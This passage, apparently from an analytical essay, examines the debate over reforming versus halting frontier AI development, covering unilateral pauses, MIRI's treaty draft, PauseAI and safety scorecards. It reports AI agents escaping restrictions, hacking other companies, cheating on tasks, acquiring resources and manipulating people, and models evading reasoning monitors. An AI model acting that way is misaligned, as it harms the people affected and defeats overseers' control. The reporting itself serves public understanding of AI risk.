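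Yudkowsky replied that moderation is itself a source of error. He pointed to a 2020 forecast from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, which put the median date for AGI at around 2050. He thought people had accepted such estimates because they sounded reasonable. One reader pointed out that the forecast covered a very wide range of dates and gave about a 25% chance of AGI by 2040. Shlegeris answered that his argument had little to do with 2020, when hardly anyone was pressing companies for specific safety measures. Another reader distinguished moderate beliefs from moderate strategies, since someone can believe that the risk is extreme and still think the best response is to talk to engineers.

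One reader raised a stronger objection, that most of the advantages Shlegeris listed would apply even more to working as a physicist. The reader compared the argument to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. "What could a company do cheaply to reduce risk?" is an easier question than "How could the world avoid extinction?", so people who work on it naturally get clearer answers, but that is no reason to think it is more important.

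Company staff also correct only the errors they can see. One reader observed that a critic who tries to persuade them every week will tend to adopt their unquestioned assumptions and the limits they regard as fixed, perhaps including the need to train the next model. Friendship makes this worse, because it is hard to conclude that a friend's work is doing harm. Another reader thought the effect was modest, since moderates mostly deal with safety researchers, who are generally not the ones doing the harm.

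A PauseAI volunteer with a background in machine learning did not recognise the description of activists. The volunteer cited a campaign over Google DeepMind's broken promises on testing, whose organisers had considered how the company's staff would feel. But the volunteer also said it was hard to have a real two-way conversation with people at frontier companies, and saw this as a trade-off of campaigning.

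Shlegeris's argument gives good reason to trust moderates about whether a particular measure would work and how a company would react to it. It gives much less reason to trust them about whether all their measures together would be enough, because company staff have a stake in the answer and no better evidence than anyone else.

### Stopping alone

Suppose three companies are within a few months of one another, and the most careful one stops. Its customers and many of its researchers move to the other two. The world reaches dangerous AI at most slightly later, and a less careful company gets there first when the most careful one might have. This is the main argument against a unilateral pause, and many people who want every company to stop accept it.

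Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the February changes by arguing that total risk depends on what all developers do. It says that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", as reported in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026). Anthropic also defends its place at the frontier by saying that it raises rivals' standards, but the argument against stopping alone does not depend on this influence.

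Karnofsky doubts that a company could shock governments into action by stopping, because of what he calls a grey zone. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from weapons misuse was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects companies to spend a long time in this position, and thinks a company that stopped during it would seem to be raising a false alarm. He can imagine a future in which a single company should stop to sound the alarm, but he does not want a company to promise this in advance, because the right choice would depend on the evidence and politics at the time.

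Stein-Perlman also thinks that a responsible developer should not pause unilaterally. But in a short comment from around the start of 2025, he wrote that it should "talk about the crazy situation it's in", give its views on the risks, discuss the costs and benefits of different actions, and say what it would do in different circumstances. In his view, no company had done this, and he said that Anthropic's published statement of its core views on safety did not count.

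A company gives up far less by speaking plainly than by stopping. Speaking plainly also answers part of the abolitionist complaint, because a company that says its work may be catastrophically dangerous, and explains why it is continuing anyway, gives the public a reason to demand rules for all AI companies. Some companies have since moved in this direction. Amodei's 2026 essay calls for a slower pace, and Anthropic now says it will publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models and on whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It has also promised to follow stricter standards when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so.

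Abolitionists object that the argument is aimed at the wrong people. Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026) is an imaginary conversation in which a supporter keeps proposing an agreement between the US and China that both sides could verify, and an opponent keeps replying that China would win if America paused alone. "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" the supporter finally says. PauseAI asks mainly for a treaty that includes China. Yudkowsky wants major powers to declare that they are willing to halt, with enough of them doing so that no country falls behind by agreeing. David Krueger would start with a conditional pause that company leaders agree among themselves, then seek one between the US and China, and finally an international pause.

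Alexander's supporter is right about the campaign's goals, but some campaigners also think that a lone pause would be better than none. A country that copies the leader's methods would slow down when the leader stopped publishing new ones, and a country with a comfortable lead might feel less need to hurry or might pause too. These things could happen, but a follower would probably still close the gap, and the careful country would have used up its lead before the most dangerous systems arrived. Trust is also a problem. One participant in the 2023 debate, commenting under *AI pause will likely backfire*, thought that a single company or country that announced a halt without assurances would not be credible.

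Abolitionists can make a better point against the companies. Each company can correctly say that stopping alone would be useless, while together they keep the race going. That claim justifies continuing only if the company is also working hard for an agreement that would let everyone stop. It does not excuse lobbying against such an agreement or telling the public that the race is safe.

### Comparing a small gain with a large one

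The choice between campaigning for reform and campaigning for a halt depends partly on probabilities that nobody knows. The figures here are illustrative, but they help show what the choice depends on.

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 30%, and a campaign for reform has a 50% chance of winning measures that would cut it to 25%. The campaign would then reduce the expected risk by 2.5 percentage points. A halt would cut the risk to 5%, a reduction of 25 points, so the same effort spent campaigning for a halt would reduce the expected risk equally if it raised the chance of a halt by 10 percentage points.

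In other words, winning a halt is worth five times as much as winning the reform. Someone whose work would make the reform one percentage point likelier should campaign for a halt instead if the same effort would make a halt more than 0.2 points likelier. Reformists think this comparison usually favors their work. A few researchers whom a company's staff respect might greatly raise the chance that it adopts a monitoring scheme, while a campaign that made a treaty between the great powers 10 points likelier would be an extraordinary success.

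An abolitionist will dispute these numbers. If the reform would cut the risk only from 30% to 29%, a campaign for a halt breaks even by raising the chance of a halt by 2 points. If the risk without either is 90%, and a halt would still bring it down to 5%, the original reform still cuts the risk by 2.5 points on average, but a halt cuts it by 85, so the break-even point falls to about 3. A reformist can answer that campaigning for a halt has its own risks. If the campaign had a 20% chance of producing only a botched, partial pause that raised the risk from 30% to 33%, it would add 0.6 points of risk on average, and the break-even point would rise from 10 to 12.4.

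The example so far assumes that winning reforms does not change the chance of a halt. The table drops this assumption but keeps the other original figures. It adds the two effects together, which slightly overstates the value of reform, because a halt would make some of the reforms unnecessary.

| Effect of reform on the chance of a halt | Expected value of the reform campaign | How much a halt campaign must raise the chance of a halt to match it |
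|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 5 points | 3.75 points | 15 points |
| None | 2.5 points | 10 points |
| Lowers it by 5 points | 1.25 points | 5 points |
| Lowers it by 10 points | 0 | 0 |
| Lowers it by 15 points | −1.25 points | Reform is worse than doing nothing |

A fairly small side effect can therefore matter more than the reform itself, and reformists have reasons to expect a helpful one. Karnofsky hoped that companies' voluntary practices would become a minimum standard for regulation, and that testing would build agreement about which systems were dangerous. A treaty would need inspectors and ways of measuring what a model can do, and reform pays for people to develop both. Shlegeris's ten employees would look for concrete evidence of danger, which could persuade a government as well as their own managers.

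Abolitionists reply that reform reassures people without slowing the companies down. A company that runs tests and employs a well-known safety team appears to have the danger under control, even if the tests would not catch the worst problems. Investors keep funding it, legislators turn to other matters, and worried researchers take jobs there. If reform raises people's confidence faster than it raises safety, it may prevent rules that would have made a larger difference.

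This could happen, but the effect may be smaller than abolitionists think. Few legislators know how good a company's safety team is, so improving its work from the inside is unlikely to reassure them much. Some reforms also cause alarm, as when an outside evaluator reports that a model tried to escape, which makes a halt more likely. A rule that bars release until the evaluator has finished also slows the company a little. Reforms that expose problems probably belong in the upper rows of the table, and those that mainly give a company something to advertise belong lower down.

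Reformists can also reduce the harm by being open about what they would support. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky was unsure whether to campaign for any particular policy, but did not want to be "even a small obstacle" if support for much bigger action grew. He worried that people might mistake his silence for opposition, so he published his views on pausing.

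## The case that no company should build frontier systems

Yudkowsky founded MIRI, now the best-known organisation calling for a halt, in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original aim was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the group was working on alignment instead.

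Twenty years later, MIRI had little hope left in that work. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it repeated Soares's verdict from 2020 that its latest research push had "largely failed", and said the wider field was very unlikely to succeed in time. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, a new strategy of "death with dignity". After ChatGPT came out, politicians and the public were more willing to discuss extinction than MIRI had expected, and MIRI made an international agreement to halt progress its main goal. Bourgon, who wrote the update, thought such efforts "very unlikely to save us", but considered every other plan he knew of even less likely to work.

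One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote. She thought technical evidence aimed at regulators and company decision-makers was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. MIRI instead gave its objective as "Shut it Down" in its May 2024 communications strategy, meaning that major powers should end frontier development worldwide.

### Four steps to a halt

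Yudkowsky and Soares gave the argument its best-known form in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central sentence, which The Decoder quotes in full, is conditional. It predicts that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI. Together with MIRI's policy papers, the book supports an argument in four steps:

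1. Developers using present methods cannot reliably give a superintelligence the goals they intend, and one with other goals would probably wipe people out.
2. Nobody can tell in advance which increase in capability will produce a system that people can no longer correct.
3. Any further increase might be the fatal one, so no company can responsibly keep scaling, which means training ever more capable models.
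4. If only the careful developers stop, the others will carry on, so governments must enforce a halt on everyone.

The book treats the first step as close to certain, but the policy argument works with a much lower probability. In MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from a 10% chance of extinction, which they say many experts accept. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at everything. They argue that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Someone who finds Yudkowsky overconfident could therefore still support the treaty.

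### Solving alignment while building

The evidence for the first step comes mainly from today's models. Scher and colleagues point out that, despite developers' best efforts to prevent it, users can still persuade models to ignore their safeguards, and models sometimes lie or find unintended ways to get a high score. If companies cannot fix these problems, they are unlikely to be ready for harder ones, which may appear only when a mistake can no longer be undone.

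Many researchers draw the opposite lesson from the same models. In 2019 Bengio, Russell and Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, debated whether AI could ever learn to understand human values. At the time, the leading systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds that contained no human values. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that some researchers now think the field is most of the way to a solution, but disputes this view. One critic of MIRI's strategy argued that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a program that improved itself, had played down the importance of computing power, and had not foreseen helpful assistants that mostly do what people ask.

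The main argument against a halt is that people can solve alignment only by working on increasingly capable systems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave reasons for this view in *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026). He wrote that progress on alignment had generally been tied to progress in AI as a whole. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, was essential to the first AI assistants. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, let researchers look for bad intentions in that working. He also reported that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly better aligned than its predecessor. He wants to build an automated AI researcher and use it to work on alignment.

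But the same essay is also some of the strongest evidence for the abolitionists. OpenAI avoids training models on the content of their written reasoning, so that the models have no incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki wrote that this method was becoming less reliable because the reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages and tool use that OpenAI does have to supervise, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. He did not expect a satisfactory theory of how models carry their training into new situations soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. He concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

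Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns, not a halt, until there were shared safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. His reason to keep building was that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure against other people's systems. His essay therefore supports the first two steps of the argument but rejects its conclusion.

Others in the field have made similar admissions. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, told the podcast host Tom Reed in June 2026 that the companies'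 plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* suggests that alignment could be as hard as the Apollo moon programme, and that researchers have seen little evidence to rule this out.

In its draft, MIRI also argues against the plan to automate alignment research. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and systems strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. Either way, developers would need good reason to trust the AI's work before they had solved alignment. This is a serious difficulty, but it doesn't prove that the plan would fail, because people can often check an answer they could not have found themselves. Nobody knows how much of alignment research can be checked this way.

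Nobody has demonstrated that present methods are good enough, but the evidence does not show that they cannot be. The lack of a demonstration may be enough to justify a halt, but only if a halt would work and its downsides would not be too great.

### Predictions and the step to extinction

Some critics think the first step isn't a scientific claim. One reader of MIRI's communications strategy, who put the chance of doom below 20%, objected that MIRI's researchers rarely made new predictions about what would happen before the catastrophe, so nobody could check the theory until it was too late. Mechanize, a company that builds AI to automate work, made the same complaint about the book in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*.

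A defender of MIRI replied that endpoints can be easier to predict than the path to them, just as climate scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather in two months. Another reader objected that a forecast for 2100 usually comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also say where it will be along the way. The objection seems right. If MIRI understands the mechanism well enough to be confident about the result, it should be able to say something about the intermediate stages.

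Yudkowsky and Soares now think that recent events support their case. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe how AI agents began escaping their restrictions inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Swarms of agents cooperated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. MIRI's theory predicts this kind of behaviour, but people with much milder views also expected models to cheat when cheating earned a higher score. Pachocki notes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face followed the rule against manipulating people but broke others that they should have understood, so their training had some effect but was not reliable. Yudkowsky and colleagues report that agents did manipulate people in a similar incident involving Anthropic.

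The second half of the first step, from wrong goals to extinction, gets less attention. Kaveh (2026), a physicist, argues in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that the doom scenarios cover at length how an AI could end up with bad goals, but give only two or three vague paragraphs to how it would kill everyone. Moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and a worldwide attack would be hard to prepare without anyone noticing. These are good reasons to doubt extinction by 2030, but they are weaker against a system that acts slowly while people come to depend on it. People could also permanently lose control of their future without dying. Kaveh does not oppose trying to understand AI better before developing it much further.

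### Not knowing which step is fatal

MIRI would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but its draft limits computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Pachocki agrees about the uncertainty. He calls large training runs experiments and says the results sometimes surprise OpenAI.

Scher and colleagues think that developers who go in small steps and test each model before training the next, as the usual reply proposes, would stop too late. Before a dangerous model exists, a treaty only has to control training. Once someone has trained one, governments must also control who runs it and on what machines, which would require much more intrusive inspection. A system that could automate AI research would make control harder still, because it might find ways to train powerful models on far less hardware.

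The events of summer 2026 partly support both sides. The agents' escapes served as a warning without causing a catastrophe, and OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development, which is roughly how step-by-step caution is supposed to work. But the escapes began in May, OpenAI disclosed them only in late July, and an outside investigation in August found that they were much worse than the first announcements suggested. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026), who runs ControlAI, urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

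Someone who accepts the first two steps can still reject the third. Uncertainty about which model will be fatal makes each new one a gamble, but people gamble when the benefits are large enough or when refusing is also dangerous. The critic who put the risk below 20% expected AI to be very good for people now alive, so they were much more reluctant to shut it down. Pachocki's argument about defence is another reason to continue. An abolitionist can answer that the benefits will still be available later, while extinction is permanent. This answer is more persuasive to someone who cares mostly about future generations than to someone who hopes AI will cure a disease they have now.

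### Other reasons for the same demand

People who are unsure about alignment sometimes support a halt for other reasons. One is that a few companies are exposing everyone to a risk that their own staff describe as serious, and nobody else agreed to it. When Jacob Coxon resigned as an Anthropic researcher in September 2026, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

This argument doesn't depend on MIRI's theory, but it supports a slightly different conclusion. Societies accept many risks that individuals never agreed to, such as air pollution and nuclear power stations, as long as governments set the limits. If the problem is a lack of consent, a legislature could provide it by voting to allow development under strict rules. People in other countries would still have no say, so the argument favours an international decision, though not necessarily a halt.

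The second reason is concentration of power, which becomes a stronger argument if alignment turns out to be easy, because an aligned superintelligence would obey somebody. Scher and colleagues estimate that, on the present course, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with little public oversight and few ways to prevent permanent authoritarian rule. People who think MIRI is wrong about how hard alignment is therefore still have a reason to support its treaty.

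However, a halt would also concentrate power, because somebody would have to enforce it. The draft treaty gives the United States and China a veto over the treaty body's decisions. As an alternative, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a 2025 scenario of AI takeover, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Its plan would slow research, force companies to be more open and distribute power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group's researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can gain time to prepare for it.

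The third reason is distrust of the companies. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in several states that would have required outside audits. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* reports that Anthropic raised money at a valuation of nearly $965 billion, then confidentially filed to go public less than a week before it proposed the option of a pause in June 2026. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also notes the timing. A company can have a financial motive for saying something true, so these motives are weak evidence about the danger. They are a good reason to want rules that do not depend on the companies' word, but audits and binding law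 would meet that need as well as a halt would.

### MIRI's draft agreement

An earlier proposal by campaigners, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have imposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 is much more detailed. It follows from the conclusion of an earlier MIRI paper, restated in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), that only one of four possible government responses to AI avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. In that response, countries first build an "off switch", meaning the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, and then probably use it to halt frontier work for a long time.

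The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first executive council, which other countries could later join. A technical agency would set the detailed limits and measure each training run by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it used.

| Training run | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report the run in advance, use only approved methods, and need written permission from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
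| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The agency could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, and people could keep using existing models. But the main limit is low enough that nobody could train a new model with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

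Governments would have 120 days to register every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move them into monitored facilities. The cutoff fits the training limits because 16 H100s, at realistic speeds, would take about a week to reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore easily exceed the lower limit, but exceeding the upper one would be impractical.

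The draft also bans some research, a step Scher and colleagues admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. They cite estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a training run that once took 10²⁴ FLOP, or two years on 16 chips, would need about an eightieth as much computation and take roughly nine days on the same chips. Without limits on research, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers. They would check compliance with the ban partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. The draft treats this as feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

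Countries that broke the rules or stayed outside would face export controls and sanctions, then other measures to disrupt their projects. The restrictions would last until conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. Signs of this could include a years-long record of success in alignment research, wide agreement that the methods work, and a single monitored project that would proceed carefully.

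### Whether a halt would work

In a 2023 essay, Nora Belrose made one of the best-known arguments that a pause would backfire. She argued that alignment researchers learn mainly by testing their ideas on capable models, so a pause would deprive them of evidence and send them back to theorising. Pachocki's account of how progress happens supports this. But three more years of building have not settled the question in her favour, because the main monitoring method developed in that time is now getting weaker.

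A critic of MIRI's draft made the related objection that alignment research needs more than time. It also benefits from money, talented people, computing power and AI assistants, and a ban on much AI research could take away several of these at once. Supporters of the draft reply that researchers already have models far more capable than those they understand, and that they could ask the treaty agency for extra computing power to run particular experiments. How much those requests would help depends on how quickly an agency run by two rival governments would approve them.

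Verification gets harder as data centres get smaller. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. They would combine limits on chips, training and research so that a project small enough to hide would be too slow to matter. This is plausible for the way companies trained models in 2025. It would fail if somebody found a way to build powerful AI with much less computation, which becomes more likely with every year of delay, judging by the draft's own figures. Scher and colleagues say the plan would be sufficient if governments adopted it today, but are less confident about later.

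Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another problem that grows with time. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models already above their main limit in mid-2025. They accept that nobody can recall published models, so the draft treaty only restricts further training. If such models become dangerous before a treaty exists, stopping new training will not be enough.

The objection American officials raise most readily is that China would not stop, which is the reason Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave in September 2026 for saying "We can't pause." Scher and colleagues think that if America stopped alone, the leading Chinese company might catch up in around six months, so their treaty would bind both countries and let each inspect the other. Bessent may still be right that China would refuse, and the draft treaty describes what inspectors would do but not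 what would persuade either government to let them in.

Even a treaty between the United States and China would leave other countries free to continue, and Scher and colleagues think the closest behind might catch up within a couple of years. They expect American and Chinese pressure to get most of these countries to join. Enforcing the treaty against those that refused could be dangerous. Yudkowsky has called for governments to be willing to strike rogue data centres, and a government that did not believe AI threatened extinction would see such a strike as an act of war. Whether that risk is justified depends heavily on how likely extinction is without a treaty. If the chance is 90%, risking war might be reasonable, but if it is 1%, the treaty could do more harm than good.

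A halt would also be expensive. According to Axios, about 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, and about a third of the country's wealth is in those shares. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would hurt industry and financial markets and give up America's technological lead. A government might accept this after a disaster, but it seems unlikely to do so because of an argument alone.

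Antitrust law, which bars competitors from agreeing to limit output, mainly affects proposals more modest than a ban. In September 2026, according to the Associated Press, paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. A law or treaty ordering every company to stop would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a government rather than agreeing among themselves. But the lawsuit may discourage voluntary pacts that could have come before such a ban.

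MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole treaty at once. Its draft includes a staged version that begins with openness and confidence-building measures and adds restrictions as political support grows. A reformist could support many of the early stages.

### PauseAI and public pressure

None of this will happen unless governments want it, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet. PauseAI, a network of volunteer groups that began in the Netherlands in 2023, tries to change that. Its organisers reason that politicians seldom put much effort into a problem that voters do not raise with them, even when experts are alarmed. Many people are already worried about AI, but few of them have told a representative. PauseAI therefore recruits them to write letters, meet politicians and demonstrate.

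MIRI accepts part of this reasoning. It wrote in its communications strategy that regulation becomes more likely the more the public calls for it, and it was glad that others were organising protests, though it did not think it would be good at them itself. But it also worried that ordinary politics would weaken strong bills into useless compromises, and thought politicians would hold firm only if they understood the danger themselves. Public pressure does not guarantee that understanding. A government could satisfy many worried voters with rules about chatbots for children or the electricity bills of data centres, and leave frontier training unregulated.

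Time may be a bigger problem. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thought superintelligence could arrive by early 2028 if nobody slowed development, and that avoiding catastrophe might require a pause or drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months. He wrote in November 2026 that most people doing non-technical work on AI safety were pursuing plans that would pay off too late. He recommended pressing the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and lobbying the state of California. He thought lobbying in Washington was promising only if an incident about ten times as serious as the Hugging Face break-in happened within six months. If he is right, a mass movement will help only if it can grow very quickly after such an incident. If development is slower than he expects, PauseAI's patient recruiting looks much more useful.

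### What abolitionists ask of one company

MIRI wants governments to act, so it asks fairly little of companies directly. In its communications strategy, it asks labs and governments to prepare the "off switch" by planning ahead and agreeing on procedures that could stop dangerous work quickly. Bourgon told Canadian members of parliament that the name was misleading because an off switch would not shut down all AI development, according to parliamentary debates published on openparliament.ca. It would give governments the technical and legal means to impose strict limits on the most powerful systems if they decided to.

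Other abolitionists ask a single company to stop now. Soares, who ranked the companies' safety policies in 2023, has argued that they should all stop making models more capable, or at least stop publishing how they do it, and that one company stopping would do some good even if its rivals did not follow. *A frontier AI company should shut down* asks any one company to close and announce that it does not want to be responsible for building the thing that kills everyone. It argues that governments would find it hard to ignore a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars doing this, and that the closure would show rivals that cooperation might be possible.

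The essay concedes that one closure would probably not produce sensible regulation or a coordinated slowdown. It answers the objection that the world would lose the company's safety research by proposing that the company spend its whole budget on safety and global coordination until the money ran out. Its researchers could study existing models or arrange access to other companies' new ones. One reader thought that only OpenAI or Anthropic could make the gesture work, because people would see a smaller company's closure as an excuse for losing money. The reader added that companies preparing to go public were unlikely to shut down.

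Anthropic has said that it would slow down or pause only if other frontier companies verifiably did the same. The essay's last questions, aimed at companies with conditions like this, are when they should shut down, how anyone will know that the time has come, and why outsiders should believe they will go through with it. A company could answer the first two this month without halting any work. The third is harder, but Jurkovic suggests it would help if staff gave outside assessors as much access and time as they need to measure how fast the company's AI is improving and to investigate incidents.

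## Whether grading companies on safety legitimises what they build

Most outsiders don't have enough access to a frontier AI company to judge it from within, so they rely on what the companies publish and what journalists and former staff reveal. Several groups use this material to publish scorecards that grade or rank the companies' safety practices. Reformists like scorecards because they let a company gain by testing its models better than its rivals do. Some abolitionists object that scorecards also legitimise building frontier AI by making it look like something a company can do well, when in their view no company should be doing it.

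### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July 2026. The institute's staff chose nine companies, mainly for the capability of their models and their continued investment in new ones, and included at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. They gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether independent experts test a model before its release and whether a company protects whistleblowers. Most of the evidence came from public documents, and some companies also filled in a survey.

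The staff sorted the indicators into six domains and gave the evidence to seven outside reviewers, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger. Each reviewer graded only the domains they knew well, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0 points). They graded the nine companies against a fixed standard, not against one another. The indicators had no set weights, and a reviewer could base a domain's grade on one damning fact. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. It kept individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

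| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
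| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letter grades are less precise than they look. The institute seems to round every score down, since xAI's 0.65 becomes an F although a D- is worth 0.7. If it rounded to the nearest step, Anthropic would get a B- and Mistral would be the only company to fail. The institute's tables give OpenAI a C, which fits rounding down because its 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, but one sentence of the text gives it a C+. Another sentence puts the top grade for existential safety at C-, although no company got above a D+.

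The reviewers could grade only what reached them. The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, that it cannot check their claims, and that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. For example, it ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, because of the breadth of its testing, on evidence that ended on 3 June. OpenAI's agents had already begun escaping by then, but the company had not yet disclosed this. The institute ranked OpenAI first even though it had noticed a related weakness, as OpenAI had indicated that outside testers finished their work only after staff had been using the model widely.

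Anthropic has led every edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. It got a C in the first, in 2024, then scored 2.64 in the summer edition (2025) and 2.67 in that year's winter edition. Its overall score has hardly changed in a year, but its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- between the winter edition and the following summer's, although it had meanwhile given up its pledge to pause alone. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. The reviewers also thought Anthropic's framework was the most detailed of the nine, and its new provisions for outside review counted in its favour. The rise may partly reflect the addition of a reviewer, and a very small change in the underlying score can move a grade by one step. Still, a company can apparently raise its grade by describing its precautions more fully while promising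 less.

### Averaging the grades, or going by the worst one

On the index's scale, Anthropic's six domain grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3 points, an average of 2.55. The published score is slightly higher because it was calculated from the reviewers' own grades, before the institute rounded each domain's average to a letter grade.

An average lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Anthropic is 0.04 points short of a B- overall, so raising its score in any one domain by about a quarter of a point would be enough. It could probably do that by publishing more about its models, without improving its plan for controlling superintelligence.

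Other rules for combining the grades are at least as natural. A vehicle inspector fails a bus that has no brakes, however good its seat belts are. Applied to AI companies, this approach would let the worst domain decide the overall grade. A less strict rule might give half the weight to existential safety and half to the other five domains together. The next table applies both rules to the four leading companies. It uses the published letter grades, so the values in the middle column are slightly low.

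| Company | Published result | Existential safety counts for half | Worst domain decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C (2.05) | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C- (1.78) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D+ (1.57) | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F (0.63) | F |

If each company's overall grade were its lowest domain grade, none would get above a D+ and six of the nine would fail. Abolitionists could use that headline, even though the reviewers, their evidence and their opinions would be the same.

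Averaging the grades is the better rule for someone who wants to know which company behaves more responsibly. If only the worst domain counted, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie, and a company with an F in existential safety could not raise its grade by protecting its whistleblowers. The average also gives weight to harms that are already happening, such as chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide. But it is a poor guide to whether any of these companies should be building superintelligence, because nothing they do in the other five domains can make up for losing control of it. The reviewers found that even the three leaders had no explicit strategy for existential safety, and one reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

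### Who makes the charge, and what supports it

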